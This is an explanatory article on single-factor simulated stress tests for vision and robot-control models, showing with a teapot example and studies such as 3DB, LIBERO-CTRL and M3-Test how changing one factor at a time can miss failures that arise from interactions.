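# Single-factor simulated stress tests: missed interactions and the limits of coverage claims

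## Simulated stress tests and the single-factor sweep

A simulated stress test finds where a computer vision model fails. The tester builds a three-dimensional scene in rendering software and sets numerical values for the camera's position, the object's orientation and the direction of the light. The software renders an image, the model classifies it, and the tester changes the settings and repeats the process. Nobody has to label the images because the tester already knows what object is in the scene, and each misclassified image comes with a full description of its scene.

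A renderer makes it easy to change one property of an image while holding the others fixed, which is much harder with photographs. Lighting, pose, background and object category are entangled in natural images, as *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) points out, so it is hard to tell which of them a model is responding to. Even ObjectNet, a photographic test set with deliberately varied viewpoints and backgrounds, doesn't let the tester change one property alone.

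Changing one factor at a time is most useful for finding shortcuts. A *shortcut* is reliance on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but does not define it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Benchmark images usually resemble the training images, so the cue works there too and the shortcut does not lower accuracy. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, deliberately created a shortcut by training a model on 30,000 images of simple shapes in which each shape's horizontal position matched its class perfectly. Test images in which shape and position varied independently revealed the shortcut, because the model's loss, a numerical measure of its error, depended on the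 shape's position.

### 3DB, an early general-purpose system

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) described a general system for such tests that groups at MIT and Microsoft Research had built on Blender, a free 3D renderer. They tried it on ResNet-18, a small and already old classifier with 69.8% accuracy on the validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The results are no guide to how current models perform, but they show well what this kind of test can find.

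The tester supplies 3D models of objects and some surroundings, then picks *controls*, 3DB's name for transformations that a good model ought to withstand. Some controls act before rendering, and 3DB's *Adding Custom Controls* gives the examples of moving objects, adding occlusion and changing the camera or the scale. Others corrupt the finished image. One control can have several adjustable quantities. The camera control in 3DB's documentation has three coordinates for the viewpoint, a zoom factor with a default range of 0.5 to 2, an aperture and a focal length. A search policy, such as a grid or a random draw, picks the combinations of values to render.

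The output is a log of every scene with the model's answer, and a dashboard for reading it. The tester picks two quantities for the axes of a heat map. For each of the others, the tester either fixes a value with a slider or averages over all values. Fixing and averaging serve different purposes, and the case studies in the 2021 paper used both.

Two of the studies changed a single property. In the first, Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight objects in seven animal skins (for example, a teapot with zebra stripes and a lemon with crocodile skin) and rendered them in various poses. The swap cut accuracy by 90 to 95% on images that the classifier had got right with the original surface. This is strong evidence that the classifier relies on texture, since it had correctly classified the unaltered counterpart of each altered image.

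The second study began with the observation that accuracy on a coffee mug fell whenever the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues wrote a control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and compared the predictions from each fixed viewpoint. The prediction stayed the same across all liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and the classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the liquid was coffee. The predictions clearly depended on the liquid, but it is less clear how often changing the liquid turned a right answer into a wrong one. The classifier recognised the mug in only 13.4% of easy renders on a white background, so some of the changes may well have been from one wrong label to another.

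In the other studies, several controls varied together. To measure the effect of background, Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from 16 classes in 20 environments at random positions, orientations and scales, then averaged the results. Accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They measured the effects of orientation and scale in the same way. One study measured accuracy across combinations of background and zoom, averaging over pose. The classifier was generally very good at recognising an orange at 2x zoom, but failed in one well-lit mountain scene. The researchers say they would have missed this failure if they had not tested the two controls in combination, and that earlier studies had mostly examined one control at a time.

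They also checked whether the simulated results held for real photographs. For each of a set of real objects, they chose five renders that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, then rebuilt the scenes in a studio and photographed them. The model's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the render in 85% of cases. Because the renders were evenly split, chance agreement would be 50%, so the simulation predicted real results much better than chance, at least for one room and one classifier. Results matched less often for metallic objects such as the hammer.

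### Factors, levels and effects

In a hypothetical test, a classifier has to name a teapot. A *factor* is a property of the scene that the tester can set, and a *level* is one of the values the tester tries for it. This test has five factors with four levels each.

| Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose | upright, side view | upright, spout towards camera | tipped on its side | upside down |
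| Camera distance | 1 m | 0.5 m | 2 m | 4 m |
| Light direction | above | left | right | behind the teapot |
| Background | grey wall | kitchen | street | forest |
| Surface texture | white glaze | steel | wood | zebra stripes |

A *configuration* is one complete choice of a level for every factor. It can be written as five digits, in the order of the table. For example, 02030 is the teapot seen from 2 m in front of the forest, with everything else at level 0. Four levels for each of five factors give 4^5 = 1,024 configurations. A person might not recognise the teapot in all of them, which is a problem for the choice of levels. The *baseline* is the configuration from which the tester makes changes, here 00000.

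The *main effect* of changing a factor is the resulting change in the outcome, averaged over all settings of the other factors. Let y(a, z) be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails, with the camera distance at level a and the other four factors at settings z. Those four factors have 4^4 = 256 joint settings. The main effect of moving the camera from 1 m to 2 m is the mean of y(2, z) − y(0, z) over all 256 of these settings.

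An average can hide large differences in a factor's effect. Suppose that, over many teapots, moving the camera back lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% in front of the grey wall, and from 90% to 30% in front of the forest. The average loss over these two backgrounds is 35 points, but the actual loss is 10 points with the wall and 60 with the forest. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

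*Cue reliance* is the dependence of a model's output on some feature of the input, whether or not it causes an error in the test. If the classifier's confidence in "teapot" drops from 0.9 to 0.6 when the glaze becomes wood, it relies on the surface, even though it still passes. Galella and colleagues tested classifiers on a 3D model of a strawberry and found that confidence shifted with the background hue and camera angle. Every shortcut is a case of cue reliance, but a classifier that relies on a spout and a handle is not using a shortcut, because those features make the object a teapot.

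### The sweep, step by step

A *single-factor sweep* changes one factor at a time and holds the others at the baseline. Statisticians call it one-factor-at-a-time testing. It goes like this:

1. Choose the factors and their levels.
2. Choose a baseline, render it, and check that the model passes. If it fails there, as ResNet-18 mostly did on the plain mug, a later failure cannot count as the effect of a change.
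3. Move the first factor to each of its other levels in turn. Render an image each time and record the model's answer.
4. Put that factor back to its baseline level and do the same with the next one, until every factor has had its turn.
5. Compare each answer with the answer at the baseline, and attribute any difference to the factor that moved.

For the teapot, the sweep renders 00000, then 10000, 20000 and 30000, then 01000, 02000 and 03000, and so on to 00003. The points form a cross centred on the baseline, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) calls a "hypercross". Each comparison gives one of the 256 differences that make up a main effect, the one with all the other factors at the baseline. This difference is guaranteed to equal the main effect only if all 256 are the same.

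The single-factor sweep is much older than image classifiers. A glossary from National Academies Press describes its use in designing material mixtures. Experts choose the "control mix" they think is most likely to perform well, then vary each ingredient from its level in that mix, casting and testing a new batch each time. The same method is commonly used to examine mathematical models. *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, by Tarantola and Saltelli, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* both call it the most popular practice in the literature, and both criticize it. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), most researchers and practitioners who don't specialize in sensitivity analysis still take the term to mean changing one variable while the others stay fixed.

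Recent work on vision models takes similar approaches. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) re-renders the same views of a pair of spheres with a different light position, then with different object colours, then with a different floor. It then randomises shapes, colours, floor and light together. *SynDORBench* (2026) uses Blender scenes to separate the effects of distance, lighting and viewpoint on vision-language models. Its sampling balances the levels of each factor separately, so every level appears about equally often, but some combinations of levels may not appear.

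### Why testers like it

Single-factor sweeps are attractive partly because their results are easy to read. Standard charts include the tornado diagram, which has one bar per factor with the longest at the top, and the spider diagram, which has one line per factor running through the baseline. If the teapot fails only on zebra stripes, a developer knows what to investigate next.

Changing one factor at a time also isolates the cause of any change in the score. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, the cameras and object centres do not move between variants, so the correct answers and the split into training and test data stay the same, and a change in the score has to come from the new light or floor.

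This argument holds only if the renderer changes one factor at a time. Sarkar built a faulty image generator in which the "style" setting also changed the object's size, by +30% for one style and −21% for another, so part of the effect of size was attributed to style. Ordinary tools can have the same problem. In 3DB, the environments used as backgrounds also light the object, so a tester who swaps a pier for a factory yard also changes the illumination. In the teapot example, all the light comes from a separate lamp, so changing the background does not affect it.

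Then there is the price. The baseline takes one render. A factor with L levels takes L − 1 more, because the baseline already covers one of its levels. For factors with L₁, L₂, … levels the sweep therefore costs

1 + Σ (Lᵢ − 1)

renders, while the full set of configurations is the product L₁ × L₂ × …. The sum grows in a straight line as the tester adds factors, and the product grows exponentially. *Scaling Analysis in a Multi-Energy System* (2024), a study of a simulated energy network, gives this as the reason for starting with one factor at a time: a cheap first pass picks out the factors without influence, and the expensive analysis can then ignore them. That is safe as long as a factor that does nothing alone also does nothing in company.

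For the teapot, the sweep takes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 renders and the full set of combinations takes 1,024. Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to render an image with a complex background. At that rate, a single worker finishes the sweep in four minutes and the full set in a little over four hours, so the full set is practical for one teapot. Real tests are bigger. The MAPS pipeline has nine factors and 2,618 objects. With four levels per factor, a sweep takes 28 renders per object and the full set takes 262,144, or about 45 days for one worker on one object. Leclerc and colleagues reached around 100 images a second by spreading the work over many processors. At that speed, the full set for all 2,618 objects would still take 79 days, for one choice of levels. Galella and colleagues tested a subset of the objects and rendered 5,000 images of each.

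The teapot example is deliberately small so that we can count everything in it. Suppose the tester runs the sweep and the classifier names the teapot in all 16 images. Those images cover one in 64 of the configurations. The other 1,008 each have at least two factors away from the baseline, and the tester has seen none of them. What do the 16 passes establish about the model, and what would have to be true of the other 1,008 configurations for those passes to establish more?

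## How a single-factor sweep misses a shortcut

The 16 passes show that the classifier can name the teapot in 16 images. If each change had the same effect whatever the other settings were, the tester could predict the result of any combination by adding the effects of its separate changes. None of the 15 changes caused a failure, so the other 1,008 configurations would pass too. But a sweep cannot test whether a change's effect depends on the other settings, because it never makes two changes at once.

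### The interaction contrast

Take one change in each of two factors, such as moving the camera from 1 m to 2 m and replacing the grey wall with the forest. Write y00 for the outcome at the baseline, y10 for the outcome after the first change alone, y01 after the second alone, and y11 after both. If the effects simply add, y11 equals y10 + y01 − y00. The *interaction contrast* is the gap between the real y11 and this prediction:

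y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) uses the same expression for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. A contrast of zero means the two factors do not interact.

In the earlier example, adding the separate losses from the two changes predicts 80% accuracy with the far camera and the forest together. The actual accuracy was 30%, so the contrast is 30 − 85 − 90 + 95 = −50 points. A single-factor sweep starting from the near camera and the wall measures the other three accuracies in this calculation but not the 30%.

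The outcome y can be an accuracy, a pass or fail (1 or 0), or the score the classifier computes before it gives an answer. The choice of outcome can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Redundant cues

Suppose a classifier learned to recognize teapots from shop catalogues, where nearly every pot was white and stood against a grey wall. It gives 1 point for the shape of a teapot, 2 for a grey wall and 2 for white glaze, and outputs "teapot" when the score reaches 3. The wall and the glaze are both shortcuts, and together they count four times as much as the shape.

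The baseline score is 5. Replacing the wall with the forest lowers it to 3, as does replacing the glaze with zebra stripes, so the classifier passes both tests. Making both changes lowers the score to 1, and the classifier fails. The contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 on pass/fail, but 1 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 0 on the score.

This can hide many failures. If every non-baseline background and texture removes its cue, and the remaining three factors have no effect, the classifier fails whenever background and texture are both off the baseline. That is 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 configurations, 56% of the total, yet the classifier passes all 16 tests in the sweep. The sweep also gets the main effects wrong. Averaged over all settings of the other factors, replacing the wall with the forest lowers the pass rate by 75 points, whereas the sweep estimates no effect. The drop is this large because three quarters of those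 settings lack the white glaze.

A tester who recorded the scores would have noticed the reliance on both cues, because the score drops from 5 to 3 when either one disappears. Adding the two drops also predicts the joint failure correctly, so in this case 16 recorded scores would be enough to predict all 576 failures. This requires access to the score, and some systems return only a label.

Something similar happens in trained networks. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which the background and a second object usually match the car's class. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a ResNet-50 classifier with standard training lost 8.3 points of accuracy when the background conflicted with the class, 10.1 when the object did, and 61.4 when both did. A single-factor sweep would have detected both shortcuts, since each change lowered accuracy on its own, but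 adding the two losses would have predicted a joint loss of only 18.4 points.

### Conjunctions

Recording scores does not help when a failure needs one particular pair of levels. Suppose another classifier fails only when the light comes from behind the teapot and the background is the forest. Backlighting turns the white pot into a dark silhouette, which is easy to see against a grey wall but not among dark trees. Lit from above, the pot stands out against the trees. The score is 5 at the baseline, 5 with the backlight alone, 5 with the forest alone and 1 with both. The sweep never combines the two, so it records a 5 every time, although the classifier fails in 64 configurations.

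A shortcut can also appear only under certain conditions. A classifier might use the background only when it cannot detect the shape, so tests in good light would not reveal that it relies on the background.

*Do Interactions Matter?* (Box, 1989) describes the best-known measured example, an experiment on ball bearings at the manufacturer SKF. Christer Hellstrand tested all eight combinations of two heat treatments, two cages (which hold the balls), and two osculations (how closely the ring's groove fits the balls). The cage made little difference. Averaged over the two cages, the relative life of a bearing was 18 with the old heat treatment and osculation, 21 with only the new heat treatment, 23 with only the new osculation, and 106 with both. Adding the separate gains to 18 predicts 26 for both changes together, so the contrast is 106 − 26 = 80.

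Manufacturers had been making bearings like these for decades. Box inferred that they had probably missed the improvement because most engineers changed one factor at a time. The example shows that two changes with small effects of their own can have a very large effect together, even in a product that engineers know well. Box picked it because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such interactions are.

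### Reversals and compensation

In a *reversal*, a change helps at one level of another factor and harms at the other. The symmetrical form is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Suppose a classifier relies on the contrast in brightness between a pot and its background. A white pot scores 5 against a dark grey wall and 2 in a bright kitchen. A dark wooden pot scores 2 against the wall and 5 in the kitchen. Across these four images, the main effect of each factor is zero, although changing either factor alone always moves the score by 3 points.

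The sweep finds both single failures here, but the tester is likely to misread them. The tester would naturally report that the classifier has trouble with kitchens and with wooden pots, even though it does very well on wooden pots in kitchens.

A less symmetrical reversal can hide a failure completely. Suppose moving the camera closer raises the score from 4 to 5 when the teapot is side-on, but lowers it from 3 to 1 when the spout points towards the camera. The classifier passes after either change alone and fails after both. A tester who changes one factor at a time misses this failure, because they test the closer camera only with the teapot side-on, where it helps.

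*Compensation* means that a second change offsets the harm from the first. Backlighting alone might lower the score from 5 to 2, while moving the camera closer alone leaves it at 5. With both changes, the score is 4 because the larger image contains enough detail. The sweep correctly finds the failure under backlighting but misses that it occurs only at some distances.

The examples compare as follows, with a pass mark of 3:

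| Pattern | y00 | y10 | y01 | y11 | Contrast on score | Contrast on pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Conjunction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Reversal (XOR) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | +6 | +2 |
| Compensation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | +2 | +1 |

Compensation can also hide interactions in averages over many cases. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, studied models that control robots from camera images and spoken-style instructions. They call a case an *emergent failure* if it passes under each change alone but fails under all of them together, and a *compensated success* if it fails under at least one change alone but passes under the combination. If the two are equally common, they cancel out and the overall success rate reveals neither.

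### The choice of baseline

Whether a sweep finds a failure depends on its baseline. If the compensation example starts with the close camera instead, the score is 5 at the baseline, 4 with the backlight alone, 5 with the camera moved back alone, and 2 with both. The model hasn't changed, but both single changes now pass, so the sweep misses a failure it found from the other baseline. The contrast on the score changes from +2 to −2.

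Which shortcut the sweep exposes also depends on the baseline. If the tester starts in the kitchen, the score is down to 3, and any change of texture lowers it to 1, which exposes the texture shortcut. The sweep doesn't expose the background shortcut, because putting the grey wall back only raises the score, and a pass stays a pass. Starting with a steel pot against the grey wall would expose the background shortcut but not the texture shortcut.

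Of the 1,024 possible baselines, 64 already combine backlight and forest, so they fail and the tester would reject them. Another 384 are one change away from that combination, and a sweep from any of these would find the failure. A sweep from any of the remaining 576 would miss it. The orange in the 3DB study is a real case of the same problem, because a sweep that started from a different zoom and a different background would never have rendered that orange at 2x zoom in the mountain scene.

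The baselines testers usually choose make a single-factor sweep more likely to miss a shortcut. The obvious choice is a typical object in a plain setting. The model is likely to pass there, and the cues from the training data are most likely to be present together. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* observes that modellers often feel comfortable with their baseline and don't want to go far from it. It also observes that moving more factors makes a model more likely to crash or misbehave, which is what a stress test should look for.

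### How much a sweep covers

Any two factors in the teapot test have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels. The sweep covers 7 of these: the pair with both factors at the baseline, and three pairs for each factor changed alone. There are ten ways to choose two factors out of five, so the sweep covers 70 of 160 pairs. The 90 it misses are the pairs in which both factors are off the baseline.

The sweep covers a smaller share of triples than of pairs. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, and the sweep includes 10 of them. Over all ten choices of three factors, that makes 100 out of 640. In general, a sweep covers 1 + t(L − 1) of the L^t combinations of t factors with L levels each. Testing more levels per factor therefore lowers the share. With ten levels per factor, the sweep covers 19 of the 100 combinations for each pair of factors.

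The sweep also covers only an unusual part of the space. It never moves more than one factor off the baseline, but about 90% of the 1,024 configurations have at least three factors off it. How much this matters depends on how closely the scenes the model will be used on resemble the baseline.

Saltelli and Annoni made a geometric version of this argument in their 2010 paper *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If three factors are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, with the baseline at the centre, their possible settings fill a cube. Moving one factor from the baseline to either limit reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. These end points all lie on the sphere that just touches the cube's faces.

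That sphere fills about half of the cube. As the number of factors k grows, its share of the volume falls quickly:

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The sphere fills 16% of the space with five factors and 0.25% with ten. A sweep covers even less than this, because it tests only points on the lines through the centre. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which applies the argument to claims about the fine-tuning of physical constants, shows the simplest case. With two factors that can each be −1, 0 or 1, changing one factor at a time from the centre reaches the five points of a cross and misses the four corners.

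The volumes in this argument should not be taken too literally, because any finite number of points fills zero volume, even if the points are chosen at random. Random points do have the advantage of not being confined to the cross. Unexplored space is also harmless if the effects add, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* makes an exception for models proven to be linear. The geometric argument also needs distances, and there is no meaningful distance between steel and zebra stripes, whereas counting pairs and triples works for any kind of factor.

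Few modellers can safely assume linearity, but many still don't explore the space of input factors properly. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* and judged that 42% failed to do so. The papers were about mathematical models in general, so the figure isn't specific to vision tests.

### Why interaction depends on the scale

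The redundant cues interact on pass/fail and do not interact on the score. Accuracy has the same ambiguity. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time at the baseline and 60% of the time after either of two changes. There are at least three reasonable predictions for both changes together:

- **Differences:** each change costs 30 points, so both cost 60, which leaves 30%.
- **Ratios:** each change leaves two thirds of the accuracy, so both leave four ninths, which is 40%.
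- **Odds:** the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 at the baseline and 1.5 to 1 after either change. Each change divides the odds by six, so both reduce them to 0.25 to 1, which is 20%.

If the measured joint accuracy is 30%, the changes do not interact on the difference scale. Joint accuracy is lower than expected on the ratio scale and higher than expected on the odds scale. Walter and Belo compare these scales for clinical trials and point out that the absence of interaction on one implies its presence on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this holds whenever both factors have an effect.

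The odds matter for classifiers because many compute an unlimited score and then convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion alone can create an interaction. Suppose the score is the logarithm of the odds for "teapot", and it is 4 at the baseline, 2 after either change alone and 0 after both, so the effects on the score add exactly. The probabilities are then about 98%, 88%, 88% and 50%. Each change alone lowers the probability by 10 points, and both together lower it by 48. Near the top of the scale, a large drop in the score barely changes the probability, so testers should record the raw score when they can get it. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, discusses the same problem with people's yes-or-no answers.

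A change of scale can remove only some interactions, although when Box wrote his paper, some people were arguing that engineers could ignore interactions because rescaling would remove them. The difference is visible in a plot of the outcome against one factor, with a separate line for each level of the other. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, some rescaling that preserves the order of the outcomes will remove the interaction if the lines do not cross, but none can if they do. The lines cross in an XOR, so it persists on every scale, as *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows for genes and environments.

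Transforming the scores also cannot remove an interaction when the lines touch. In the conjunction, three of the four scores are equal, and they stay equal on any scale while the fourth remains lower. Box's example was a rabbit hutch that produces no young rabbits when it is empty or holds only a doe or only a buck, but produces eight when it holds both.

The right scale for a stress test depends on the question. Someone looking for shortcuts learns more from the model's scores, while someone deciding whether to deploy it needs to know about wrong answers, even when the factors' effects on the scores are additive. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales when the appropriate one is uncertain. That seems sensible for vision models too, since it needs no extra renders.

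### What independence predicts

Testers who have only separate success rates often multiply them to predict joint success. If 75% of teapots pass with the backlight and 75% pass in front of the forest, multiplying gives about 56% for both. The calculation makes two assumptions that are easy to confuse.

Multiplying the pass rates of the backlight and forest tests to estimate how many teapots would pass with both changes at once relies on two assumptions. The first is that passing one test is unrelated to passing the other. Sawada and Kasahara point out that two rates of 75% can come from failures on the same quarter of cases or on different ones, so the share of teapots that pass both single tests could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. The second assumption is that the same share will pass when the changes happen together. But some teapots can pass both single tests and fail the combined one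 (emergent failures), while others can fail a single test and pass the combined one (compensated successes). The separate rates therefore put no limit on the joint rate.

Sawada and Kasahara isolate the effect of combining changes by running the same cases under each change alone and then under all changes at once. In their made-up example of six cases and six kinds of change, three kinds cause no failures, and the other three cause one failure each, on a different case each time. Multiplying the success rates predicts that (5/6)³, or 58%, of cases will pass the joint test. Only three of the six cases (50%) pass all the single-change tests, and only two (33%) pass the joint test, so the prediction is 25 points too high. About 8 of those points come from how the single-change failures are spread over the cases, which the tester could have worked out from the single-change tests. The other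 17 come from combining the changes, which only the joint test can reveal.

Simple multiplication also counts the baseline failures more than once. If a model succeeds on 90% of cases at the baseline and two changes have no effect, multiplying the two single-change success rates gives 81%, but the true joint rate is 90%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another test of robot-control models, uses a measure that avoids this. Among successful trials, it calculates the covariance between the presence of one change and the presence of another. If the tester runs all four combinations equally often, the covariance is zero exactly when y11 × y00 = y10 × y01, which is the condition for no interaction on a multiplicative scale.

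If a sweep records only passes and failures, and every test passes, none of these rules can predict the failures it missed. Adding fifteen effects of zero and multiplying sixteen passes both predict that the classifier will name the teapot in all 1,024 configurations, but the classifier with redundant cues names it in only 448.

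## How often combined changes alter the outcome

The teapot classifiers are invented, so they show how a sweep can miss a failure but not how common such failures are. The best evidence of their frequency comes from experiments that tested the same cases under single and combined changes.

### Six changes to a robot's task

Sawada and Kasahara built such an experiment, LIBERO-CTRL, from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks like picking up the salad dressing and placing it in a basket. They drew ten starting states for each task, for a total of 400 cases, and fixed in advance one change of each of six kinds for every case. The changes affect the camera's position, the lighting, the image quality, the robot's starting pose, how accurately the robot carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. Six robot-control models attempted every case seven times at each of three levels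 of severity, once under each change alone and once under all six together, for a total of 8,400 attempts per model.

The simplest prediction is that a case passes the joint test if it passed all six single tests, and fails otherwise. The two kinds of exception are emergent failures and compensated successes. The table gives both as shares of the 400 cases, for five of the 18 combinations of model and severity. The net effect is the joint success rate minus the share of cases that passed all six single tests.

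| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | All changed outcomes | Net effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.3) |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 (includes zero) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.0 to +6.5) |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 (−13.5 to −0.5) |
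| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 (−19.5 to −2.8) |

The 34.5% for VLA-JEPA is the highest share of changed outcomes in the study. For UniVLA, the two kinds of change nearly cancel out. At mild severity, 116 of its 400 cases changed outcome, with 66 failing only in combination and 50 passing only in combination, and the net effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The net effect was distinguishable from zero in 10 of the 18 combinations, and its direction varied. For SmolVLA at medium severity it was +5.5 points, meaning the model did better under all six changes together than expected from its single-change tests.

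The single-test failures also overlapped. In five of the six models, at every severity, more cases passed all the single tests than the product of the six success rates would predict. For OpenVLA-OFT at mild severity, the difference was 4.6 points. Some starting states seem fragile in general and fail under several different changes.

The design is a limited guide to single-factor sweeps. Each of the six changes already alters several factors. A camera change, for example, can alter the angle, height and distance together, so a strict sweep would test even less than these single tests did. The joint test applies all six changes at once, so it cannot show which two or three of them caused a failure. Some models also failed nearly every case under a single change, so the joint test could hardly lower their scores. PredVLA failed almost every case when only the instruction was reworded, and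 it passed at most 1.2% of joint tests at any severity. UniVLA passed only 3.8% of cases under a severe camera change alone.

### How much of this is chance?

In LIBERO-CTRL, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the 400 joint tests at mild severity, and 39 of those failures (75%) were on cases that had passed every single-factor test. This is not strong evidence that single-factor tests miss most of what matters, because 88% of all cases had passed every single-factor test. If the joint failures had fallen on cases at random, about 88% of them would have been on such cases. The single-factor tests did carry some information, since VLA-JEPA failed the joint test on 27% of the cases with a single-factor failure and 11% of the rest.

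VLA-JEPA is also one of three models in the study that choose their actions partly at random, so the same case can pass one attempt and fail the next. Suppose each of the six changes adds a 2% risk of failure to any attempt, the risks are independent, and all cases are equally hard. A case then has a 0.98^6, or 88.6%, chance of passing all six single tests and the same chance of passing the joint test. About 10.1% of cases would pass all six single tests but fail the joint test, and another 10.1% would fail at least one single test but pass the joint test. About 20% of cases would therefore change outcome even with no interaction between the changes on the multiplicative scale. VLA-JEPA's corresponding measured rates were 9.75% and 8.75%.

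Sawada and Kasahara checked for this by repeating all 8,400 attempts for each of the three stochastic models with a different random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. They conclude that the changed outcomes are not simply due to randomness in the models. But the repeat runs don't rule out randomness, because chance also produces stable rates. In the example with 2% risks, a second run would again give about 10% of each kind, but in different cases. Sampling error alone would typically move each rate by about 2 points.

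Comparing the two runs case by case would settle how far emergent failures are due to chance. If they were pure chance, as in the example, only about 4 of the 400 cases would be emergent failures in both runs, compared with about 40 if they were fixed properties of the cases. The number could easily fall in between if some cases are close to the boundary between success and failure. Sawada and Kasahara have released the outcome of every attempt in the main experiment, and the same records from the repeat runs would be enough to make this comparison.

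The objection is much weaker for UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which are not among the stochastic models. Their rates of changed outcomes, 29.0% and 27.25%, should be repeatable if the simulator is. These two results are therefore better evidence than VLA-JEPA's that combining changes can reverse the outcome of a particular case.

The repeat runs also weakened two conclusions at medium severity. The net effect for π0.5 shrank from −7 to −3 points, and SmolVLA's positive effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

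### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

Wan and Wang (2026) did check case by case in *M3-Test*. They tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 1,500 questions about photographs. They applied five kinds of change to the image (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the text (typing slips, neighbouring keys, misread characters, spacing and capital letters), each at four strengths. That gives 20 altered images and 20 altered texts per question, and 400 possible pairs.

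Each joint test reused the altered image and text from the corresponding single tests, so a failure that appears only in the joint test must come from the combination. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "Black", when only the photograph was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

Wan and Wang then selected the questions that each model had answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single tests.

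| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Share that failed at least one joint test | Share of all their joint tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61.4% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21.3% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 28.7% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 25.8% | 0.42% |

The last two columns differ so much because each question has 400 chances to fail. The 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL failed about 7 of their 400 joint tests on average. If failures had been spread randomly over all 540 questions, a failure rate of 0.51% would have affected about 87% of them. The actual share is much lower because failures cluster on certain questions.

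For the same reason, the 26–29% figure depends on how many combinations the testers try, and is not the chance that a user of a Qwen model will see a failure. With only three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change, the average share of affected questions fell to 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL. A larger set of changes would presumably raise the share above 29%. There were also ten times as many joint tests as single tests, so the joint tests had more opportunities to find a failure.

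The models always chose the most probable next word rather than picking at random, but small numerical differences between runs could still have changed an answer. When Wan and Wang reran the joint failures, about 90% recurred for each model (998 of 1,111 for Qwen2.5-VL and 993 of 1,098 for Qwen3-VL). At least one failure recurred for 151 of the 155 affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and for 161 of the 170 for Qwen3-VL. Wan and Wang also reran an equal number of joint tests that had originally passed, and only 3 failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 7 for Qwen3-VL.

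The passing tests in this check came from the same affected questions, so the check doesn't measure how often a question with no recorded failure would fail in a complete repeat. Any such failures wouldn't weaken the main result, because they would raise the share of affected questions.

Grading was another possible source of error, because a language model judged most answers that did not match a reference exactly. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 records from questions whose status depended on a single failure and confirmed 57 (80%) as valid joint failures. The error rate over all failures is probably lower, because they deliberately chose the weakest evidence.

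These results come from models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Wan and Wang caution that larger models may give different fractions. A newer model can also fail questions that its predecessor passed. Qwen2.5-VL passed 385 questions in all 441 forms (the original, 40 single changes and 400 combinations). Qwen3-VL, which is more accurate overall, failed 78 of those questions in at least one form.

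### Testing only the strongest combinations

A tester who can't run all 400 joint tests might run only the most severe ones, but passing those does not guarantee passing the milder ones. Among the questions that passed every single-change test and all 25 combinations with both changes at full strength, 14.1% still failed another combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL. Testing all 100 combinations with equal strength in both changes reduced these shares to 8.1% and 7.1%.

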